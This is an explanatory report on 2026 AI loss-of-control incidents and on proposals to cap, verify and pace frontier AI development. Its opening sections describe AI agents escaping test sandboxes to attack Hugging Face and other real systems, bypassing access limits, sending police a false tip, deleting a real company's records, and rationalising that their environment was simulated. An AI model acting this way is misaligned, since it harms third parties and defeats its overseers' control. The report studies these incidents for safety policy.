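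The damage was limited. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. It had to rebuild the affected machines and replace the credentials. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products, but it paused some training while it improved security.

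Judged by its cost, this incident was a "deviation" on Apollo's scale. It is less clear that it was "easy to contain", because the agents remained active in OpenAI's systems for six days after they lost access to Hugging Face. A score based only on cost doesn't measure how hard an incident is to contain.

Safeguards on other companies' models also hindered the response. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, which blocked its requests because they contained real attack code. It then turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself. Limits on release can therefore hinder defenders as well as attackers.

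### Disputes over OpenAI's account

At first, outsiders complained that OpenAI had disclosed too little. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more detail and that Brockman had avoided journalists' questions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million of compute for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*.

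In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security expert Marcus Hutchins said that OpenAI's announcement was publicity first and an apology second. He also said that the law was unclear, because a hacking offence depends on whether someone knowingly broke into a system.

OpenAI published its full report on 26 August, the same day as METR's. METR's outside investigation answered many questions about what the agents did, but its scope was narrow. OpenAI chose the dates it covered and could remove confidential details. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or the full extent of the break-in. They spent six days on site and had so much material that they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the agents had misled it.

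### Anthropic's incidents

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases involving its own models. They fell into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on someone else's server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites.
- It got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access code.
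- It evaded limits on its own tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the US. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a false tip about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal impact. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

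The company considered these cases much milder than four it had disclosed earlier in the year. In those four, Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but an outside partner's hacking tests had mistakenly left it connected. In one test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target and deleted some of that company's records.

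Anthropic first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated. It changed its view after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript and gave it stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. The researchers concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

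The UK's AI Security Institute found similar behaviour when it gave Mythos 5 internet access on purpose. In 9 of 43 test runs, the model went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Security lapses or an early warning?

*A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that critics of the industry argue many of these events were security lapses by the companies. The companies' own findings strongly support this view. OpenAI had monitoring software that would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but it was not using the software on the ExploitGym tests. In later experiments, the safeguards and instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure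 by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic believes that its four earlier incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline, as intended.

Poor security explains how the agents could reach other companies' systems, but not why they attacked them. OpenAI had tested the isolated environments beforehand, and the agents escaped through previously unknown flaws. Researchers told Axios that better security alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies.

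Amodei accepts that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and cost little, but argues that a more capable group of similarly misaligned agents could have caused a catastrophe. In September 2026, he worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, far above Apollo's threshold for bounded loss of control.

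Amodei assumes that capability will grow faster than alignment and security improve. There is some evidence against this. When Anthropic recreated parts of its incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time in one test, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But 30% is high, and the newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated, so the result may not carry over to the real world. OpenAI also expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar capabilities soon, and some of these models may run without any monitoring. Amodei's timetable is therefore speculative, but the danger he describes does not depend on OpenAI repeating its mistakes.

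### What experts think of the danger

Expert opinion in 2026 ranges from dismissal to the expectation that AI will kill everyone, which is Mowshowitz's view of rapid self-improvement.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the Planned Obsolescence site in August that, in her personal view, the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot, and perhaps the last one. OpenAI also called it a warning shot, and said that current models made loss-of-control incidents possible. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic because he thought AI companies were behaving irresponsibly. In September he acknowledged that it was very difficult to convey specific scenarios in which AI would end humanity (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Here Are Some AI Doomsday Scenarios*).

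The same article quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk. He said the doomsday arguments "don't really hold water" and helped the leading companies recruit certain kinds of people. Ortutay and Chan also report more limited scepticism from the think tank RAND, whose researchers concluded in 2025 that AI could not "at present" cause a nuclear catastrophe that wiped out humanity.

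Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, a column by a journalist whose fiancé works at Anthropic, argued that few people seemed ready to face the implications of the Hugging Face attack. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* recalled that sceptics used to say AI would need "magic" to get the money and computing power for rapid progress, and that companies then got both by ordinary means. That history is a reason not to dismiss a scenario because it sounds far-fetched, but it doesn't make any particular scenario likely.

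RAND's conclusion and the judgement on loss of control in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* may be out of date, because both predate the incidents described above. The newer warnings reflect those incidents, but several come from people who work for AI companies or left them in protest. None of these judgements includes a probability, so they show that informed people disagree but not how large the risk is.

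### Which limits would help

The table compares four kinds of limit: a ceiling on capability, a slower pace of development, restrictions on release, and confinement, which includes limits on what a system can reach. It assumes that developers follow the rules, and none of these limits would stop a developer who evaded them. The last two rows show harms that the limits would not prevent even if every developer complied.

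| Scenario | Ceiling | Pace | Release | Confinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control of an autonomous system | Strong, if set below the level at which a system could escape | Gives time to find and correct misalignment | Weak, since a system could escape before release | Strong, until the system can defeat it |
| Cyberattack by people | Limits the most powerful tools | Gives defenders time to repair software | Strong, through checks on users and secure weights | Weak, if the attackers run the model themselves |
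| Biological attack by people | Partial, since a specialised model may need little compute | Gives time to prepare vaccines and other defences | Strong, for models not yet public | Weak, if the attackers run the model themselves |
| Runaway recursive self-improvement | Strong, if it covers models used inside companies | Strong, since it acts on the process directly | None, since the process needs no release | Partial, by keeping models away from the training of their successors |
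| Failure of a widely shared model | Weak, since a less capable model can also fail | Gives time to arrange alternatives | Partial, by restricting use in essential services | Partial, by limiting the damage but not restoring the service |
| Misuse of an open-weight model that is already public | None | None | None | None |
| Gradual social harm from an ordinary product, such as the email assistant | None | None | None | None |

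## Ceilings on what AI may be able to do

Proposals for a ceiling on AI range from a one-sentence petition to a draft treaty with fifteen articles. Most aim to prevent superintelligence, but they differ over where the limit should be, how to measure it and who should enforce it.

### Petitions and red lines

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably. According to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025), the first 700 or so signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reports that the total later passed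 50,000. A comment on plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post about the launch, quotes a poll in which 64% wanted proof of safety before anyone develops superhuman AI and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

The statement could attract such different people partly because it does not define superintelligence in measurable terms or name anyone to enforce the ban. A company could not tell from it whether its next training run was acceptable. In March 2023, the institute had made a more specific demand, for a six-month halt to AI training. Silicon Valley did not heed it, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025).

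Calls for AI "red lines" name particular abilities or uses to forbid. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, announced during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026. Its suggestions include bans on AI systems that copy themselves without authorisation and on AI control of nuclear weapons. A government can support limits like these without believing that superintelligence is near. A ban on a use, such as nuclear command, is fairly clear to those who must obey it, but a ban on an ability is harder to follow because a developer may discover the forbidden ability only once a model has it.

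The campaign group ControlAI wants a response to the risk of human extinction that would last at least 20 years. Its plan, *A Narrow Path*, relies on countries acting together rather than one state imposing a solution on the rest. Draft treaties would turn such aims into rules. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, and a much more detailed draft followed two years later.

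### The MIRI draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, worked mainly on technical AI safety until 2023, when it began to turn towards policy, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) explains. In November 2025, its Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until they could do so safely, which might take decades. The reason, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), is that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods.

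Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the United States and China at the head of a coalition that would try to include every country. The core of the treaty is a compute cap, with different rules for different amounts of training:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| New model, above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
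| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Any other run above 10²² operations | Needs an advance report, approved methods, and written permission from US and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Any run below 10²² operations | Unrestricted |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations each. People could go on using those models, but nobody could train another on that scale without a special exemption, such as one for medical technology or self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods will get more capability from the same compute. They point out that earlier treaties also set limits below what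 countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the leading naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

The draft also limits hardware. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia data-centre chip, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Each country would have 120 days to find its clusters and submit a register of them, which it would update at least every 90 days. Large data centres could stay where they were, under the same owners. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely.

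The most controversial part restricts research. A technical body would control or prohibit work on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites, and on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but argue that without these restrictions AI would keep improving under any compute cap. Their closest precedent is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone created it. Whether the American constitution allows this is unsettled.

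They think governments could enforce the research ban because few people work at the frontier. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, perhaps a few hundred of them critical. Officials would interview researchers, follow their careers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. This might work against a large company, but the draft's commentary acknowledges that a handful of people developing a new approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to notice.

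### Who would hold power under the draft

An Executive Council would run the coalition, with the United States and China as its first members. Each could veto the technical body's decisions, and the council could amend the treaty without the consent of the coalition's other members. American and Chinese inspectors could refuse permission for a medium-sized training run in any member country. In return, other members could keep and buy AI chips, which the coalition would deny to non-members. Governments with AI ambitions of their own, such as France or India, might consider this a poor bargain.

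A more serious weakness is that the United States and China could each block a "challenge inspection" of their own sites. Any member that suspected another of cheating could request one, and the suspect would have to open the site within 24 hours, but the Executive Council must first approve the inspection by consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as the model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes against it. The MIRI draft partly compensates by giving the United States and China all the technical body's data and letting them continue to spy on each other.

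Enforcement would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. If these failed, or if there was no time for them, members could take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the council would review each action afterwards. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its chip clusters. It would still face Protective Actions if it then tried to build superintelligence.

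North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Scher and colleagues themselves cite this case as evidence that barriers to withdrawal may fail. Enforcement would be hardest against the two countries in charge, since both have nuclear weapons and together they have most of the world's frontier AI. The draft answers that leaders who understood the danger would not want to cheat. Whether rivals would comply is one of the main disputes over containment.

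The draft also relies on an outdated assumption that existing models cannot do much to advance AI research, so governments can concentrate on new training. According to the commentary, this appeared true in August 2025, but once a model can substantially automate AI development, limits must also cover how people run it. By late 2026, models were doing much of the research work at OpenAI and Anthropic. The draft's research ban would make such use illegal, but inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from millions of ordinary requests. A treaty signed now would therefore need more intrusive monitoring than the draft calls for.

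### Why compute is only a proxy for capability

A practical advantage of a compute cap is that developers and inspectors can both work out in advance whether a run will break it. A run's total compute is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the run. An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, and in practice might reach half that. Sixteen of them would then do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach the 10²² line in about a week but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, so the draft's hardware limit helps to enforce its compute cap.

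Regulators, however, want to limit capability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit it directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Limiting compute is the substitute, and it works less well as developers learn to get more capability from each operation.

Suppose that a capability takes C operations to produce today, and that the amount needed falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, it takes C ÷ rᵗ operations. The capability becomes possible under a cap of K operations when

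t = log(C ÷ K) ÷ log(r)

If a dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ operations today, the cap is 10²⁴, and the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, it will reach the cap in log(100) ÷ log(3), or about 4.2, years. A developer could then produce the capability legally.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 study of language models by Ho and colleagues, on which the MIRI draft relies. Their estimate was uncertain, with the compute needed for a given performance halving every 5 to 14 months, or falling by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. The study was also done before AI began to do much of the research. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. If compute efficiency, which that estimate did not cover, also improved twice as fast, a threefold yearly fall would become ninefold.

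| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10²⁶ becomes 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (slow end of the 2024 estimate) | 7.8 years |
| 3-fold (central estimate) | 4.2 years |
| 5.3-fold (fast end of the 2024 estimate) | 2.8 years |
| 9-fold (central estimate at twice the speed) | 2.1 years |

Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2. Another jump of that size would shorten the 4.2 years to about 2.4, and regulators might have little warning.

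One remedy is to lower the cap every year. To keep capability constant at the threefold rate, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²³ after one year and 1.1 × 10²³ after two. The hardware limit would also have to fall, from sixteen H100s to about five, then two, and in the third year to less than a single chip. Governments would soon be monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible. A falling cap can therefore work for several years, but not indefinitely while methods continue to improve.

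Capability tests are a second remedy. Under the draft, the technical body could test models trained within the limits and tighten the thresholds if the models were more capable than expected. In an emergency, its director could tighten them immediately for up to 30 days. The body could also halt a monitored training run that showed worrying results. Tests measure capability more directly than compute does, but they take place after at least part of the training is done. They are also less reliable now that some models can detect when they are being tested.

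Only limits on research reduce the rate of improvement. If they halved that rate, the 4.2 years in the example would become 8.4. They are also the most intrusive remedy, since they require governments to decide which ideas scientists may pursue. The case for a long-lasting compute cap depends heavily on accepting such limits.

A cap on training also misses the gains that models make by computing for longer when they answer a question. Keep the Future Human (Aguirre, 2025), an essay by a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, therefore adds a limit on how fast a model can run. Its example limits are 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running a model, the second being roughly the top speed of 50,000 H100 chips. Under this proposal, the United States would begin on its own by asking companies to stop training above the limit, but could lift the pause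 if other countries refused to follow.

Aguirre's training cap is 1,000 times higher than MIRI's, a gap of more than six years of progress at the threefold rate. Both proposals come from people who want to prevent superintelligence, so the gap shows how little anyone knows about where danger begins. A low cap gives up more of AI's benefits, while a high one may take effect too late.

### How governments could verify a compute cap

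A country that obeyed the cap would want evidence that others were doing the same. MIRI's draft combines several methods, since each leaves something out:

1. Count the chips. Officials would track new chips from the factory and make owners declare existing clusters. New chips are fairly easy to count because so few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines they require. A register misses chips that people already own and don't declare.
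2. Check where the chips are. A chip can reply to a signal from a trusted server, and the delay shows the greatest distance at which it could be, since no signal travels faster than light. An owner might defeat the check by refusing to install the necessary software. A chip's location also reveals nothing about what it is computing.
3. Search for undeclared data centres. Intelligence agencies can look for large buildings and heavy electricity use, and police can examine sales records. Scher and colleagues think that agencies could probably find a site with 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.
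4. Watch what declared chips do. Inspectors and cameras would be on site, and operators would report their work so that inspectors could rerun some of it. Power, heat and network traffic also give clues. Training moves far more data between chips than ordinary use does, so slow cables could permit one and prevent the other. Reinforcement learning blurs the difference, because much of it consists of a model attempting tasks, as it would in ordinary use.
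5. Inspect suspicious sites. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. During the 24 hours before inspectors entered, officials could search vehicles leaving the site, but the people inside could still delete files.
6. Protect whistleblowers. The draft cancels confidentiality agreements that would silence them and offers asylum to them and their families. A whistleblower can reveal a secret project that no satellite would find. A small and loyal team may not produce one, and a repressive government might punish informants whatever it had signed.

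The biggest gap is a hidden, medium-sized cluster. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, but 1,000 would need about 12 days if they worked together as efficiently. The 1,000 chips would cost about $31 million at 2025 prices, which many governments and companies could afford. The 16-chip limit makes such a cluster illegal, but intelligence agencies might not find one that small, so detection would depend mostly on sales records, local police and informants.

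Military sites are another problem. The draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive facilities, because governments would not otherwise accept the treaty. But a state would be most likely to hide a forbidden project in those facilities.

Better chips could eventually make some of this easier. *Keep the Future Human* describes chips that stop after a licensed amount of computing until a regulator renews the licence. It also describes "attested training", which lets a developer prove cryptographically what code, data and compute produced a model. Scher and colleagues expect that controls able to withstand a capable state would take another two to five years to develop. Until then, they want inspectors to remain on site and chips to be switched off wherever monitoring is not good enough.

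### Export controls and smuggling

Export controls are the part of this system that already exists. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and later rules affected dozens of countries. The controls also cover chipmaking machines, which matter more in the long run because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones.

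Controls on sales have several weaknesses. A buyer in a restricted country can get chips through an intermediary elsewhere or rent them in a foreign data centre. The controls also give the restricted country a reason to make its own chips, and China already has an emerging chip industry. As with hidden clusters, 1,000 stolen or diverted chips would be a tiny share of world production but enough to exceed MIRI's cap in less than two weeks.

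Smuggling damages a ceiling much more than it damages an economic policy. A control meant to keep a rival behind has largely succeeded if it stops most chips, but a worldwide ban on superintelligence must stop every cluster large enough to build it. However, superintelligence may require far more compute than 10²⁴ operations, in which case a few smuggled chips would not be enough.

MIRI's treaty would also change the purpose of export controls. The United States now uses them against China, but the treaty would make China a joint enforcer. Members could normally sell each other chips, but would still need the council's agreement to sell chip-making machines. The United States would have to give up much of its present advantage, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead in AI among the treaty's drawbacks.

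### Deterrence through sabotage

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a scheme they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Under their scheme, if a state made an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could go as far as bombing data centres. Since every leading state would expect this, none should make the attempt, even if rivals don't trust each other or sign any agreement.

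MAIM is one of three parts of their strategy. The second is non-proliferation, aimed mainly at terrorists and rogue states, and the third is competitiveness, under which states use AI to strengthen their economies and armed forces. The strategy therefore allows a good deal of AI progress. Its ceiling is informal, set at the point where a state believes its rivals would attack.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI projects are easy enough to sabotage that this form of deterrence already exists. Iran's nuclear programme partly supports their claim. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. But the sabotage delayed the programme without ending it, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

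The main objections concern how a state would know when to act and what would follow if it did:

- AI progress has no clear trigger. A bid for dominance may look like ordinary commercial research, so a state could miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.
- A government that expects sabotage has reason to hide its data centres, protect them and keep copies of its model weights elsewhere. Destroying one site might then achieve little.
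- An attack on a data centre in a nuclear-armed country could start a war.
- If two rivals advance at the same speed, neither is dominating the other, so neither has a reason to attack. Both could still lose control of their systems.

The last objection is the most serious for anyone who wants containment, because it applies even if deterrence works as planned. MAIM discourages any one state from racing ahead of the others, but it doesn't limit how far all states can advance AI together.

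Clearer rules could reduce the other problems. States could agree on what would provoke an attack and let inspectors confirm that they had not done it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* examines how likely a "Threat of Sabotage" regime is and how states could make it more stable, including through agreements. With enough rules of this kind, MAIM would start to resemble the kind of treaty it was meant to replace. MIRI's draft treaty also relies on the threat of force, but it defines the forbidden activity in advance and commits members not to retaliate.

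### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November 2026, four American non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they asked the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best they had when the suit began. They also asked it to stop the companies from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research on more capable ones.

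The case relies on California's Unfair Competition Law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement
- developing superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AI that at least matches people across most mental tasks)
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
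- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The advocacy groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, which means harming the public's health or its use of property. To show that the harm affects them directly, the groups say they have had to divert resources from other work (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

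Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies do not understand or reliably control their current systems, and that the danger will grow as they build more capable ones. It cites the attack on Hugging Face and other incidents, including one in which an AI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government healthcare database. It also quotes the companies' leaders, including Amodei, who has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

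The incidents are good evidence that existing models can cause harm. They offer less support for banning all future models, because a better-secured model could be both more capable and safer. The executives' warnings help the plaintiffs show that the companies knew of the danger, but a warning about AI's long-term future doesn't establish that the next model will be unlawful.

The proposed order would also be hard to apply. A new model may write better software than its predecessor but give worse medical advice, and a judge would have to decide whether it was "more capable" overall. Each company would have a different ceiling, set by its own best system, so the order would preserve the lead of whichever company was ahead. Developers outside the case, including those in China, could continue building more capable systems. A law could set one measurable limit for every company in the country,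 and Congress already has several AI bills to consider.

Other plaintiffs want conditions on development instead of a complete freeze. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Eight states want to stop the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values. As of mid-November, Florida's request was pending and no court had ruled on the non-profits' claims.

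AI companies also face legal risk if they slow down together. Bot Mutiny cites a CBS News report on a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

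## Limits on the speed of progress

A speed limit controls how quickly AI improves without setting a ceiling on its capabilities. Supporters call this "pacing", which means slowing capability growth enough for safety work to keep up, without halting development. The most detailed plan comes from Amodei, whose own company would also have to slow down.

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners were already asking for one. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. If slowing down gave developers "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, and they used that time to improve alignment, he believes they could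 greatly reduce the risk. It is therefore fair to judge his proposals by whether they would gain a year or two.

### The three steps of September 2026

Amodei published his first essay on pacing after the attack on Hugging Face. It has three steps, which need not happen in order:

1. Embedded evaluators: each frontier company gives a team of outside assessors continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
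2. Democratic coordination: companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warns that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Global coordination: democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The United States would keep its export controls on chips. The White House has since taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

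*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably. OpenAI's most concrete proposal since then is its set of adjustable limits, which would slow progress only if a developer reached a threshold before its safeguards were good enough.

Some of the pressure comes from inside the industry. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) asks what pacing means in practice, citing an open letter by employees of frontier AI companies. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have also warned that AI could soon slip out of human control.

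### Five principles for a law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a US law with five elements:

1. Risk assessment: a company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
2. Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test frontier models.
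3. Embedded evaluators: every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement: a company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.
5. Pacing the frontier: the authorities would block models that reached certain levels of capability "without corresponding improvements in safety and security", in words quoted by ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

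The government's power to block releases would extend to internal training and use, through a defined administrative process. Lifland (2026) supports this power in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* but expects constant disputes, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

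The fourth and fifth principles both slow development. The fourth sets a waiting period of a fixed number of days, so nobody has to decide whether a model is safe enough. The fifth could hold a dangerous model back for much longer, but only if regulators can tell that safety has fallen behind. Lifland would prefer a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research, which also would not require regulators to judge safety.

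Amodei wants the federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

### What a waiting period forbids

Companies have used AI for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data, and Amodei does not want to ban this. He is concerned about "full" recursive self-improvement, without people involved, and proposes a waiting period to separate the two. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, nobody could use a significantly more capable frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

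The company could test the new model during the wait, and its researchers could carry on with older models. A law would need to say when the wait begins and which models it covers. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, suggests how this could work:

- A developer saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. It sends an auditor a "hash" of a checkpoint, which is a short fingerprint of the exact weights.
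- It may then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until the wait ends. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.
- The rule covers a family of models once any checkpoint is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. A developer therefore couldn't escape the rule by improving its models in many small steps.
- Training can continue during the wait. A ban on training would encourage developers to save fewer checkpoints for testing, and better methods would pile up in the meantime.
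- In an emergency, the auditor can release one checkpoint early, for example to counter a harmful model that is already causing damage.

A fingerprint proves which model has completed its waiting period, but not what engineers are doing with the other models. Safety work and capability work also overlap. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful for research.

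California legislators are considering a version of this rule in SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill would stop the largest developers from using a frontier model for AI research for a set period after the last change to its weights. Developers could still train the model, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security. The bill would also cap the share of a developer's compute that goes to frontier research, including experiments and running AI agents.

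Both rules would take effect in April 2027. They would apply to developers that had spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the previous year and had trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations. Lifland and colleagues support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

### Anthropic's wait and its delayed model

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day waiting period "as an experiment" for each new model that advances the frontier, and Amodei says the company may lengthen it. The Straits Times notes that 14 days is much shorter than the wait he recommends for everyone, and attributes the gap to pressure from competitors and investors.

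Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety by January. The company moved staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Fixing that many issues suggests the time was useful, although the count does not measure how serious they were.

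According to ABC News, Amodei argues that six weeks is "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But staff can still improve their methods and run experiments while one training run is delayed, so the eventual model may be better than the one they would have started in November. Lifland estimates that the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, and thinks this is a slight underestimate. On that estimate, almost all of the postponement's value comes from the security work.

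Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though a single day's movement can have many causes.

### Embedded evaluators

Because a waiting period applies inside a company, outsiders can't normally see whether staff are obeying it. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, who would check that the company was keeping its commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trained its models as well as the finished products. He compares them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has since advocated similar steps across the industry.

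METR's work at Anthropic is an early example. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

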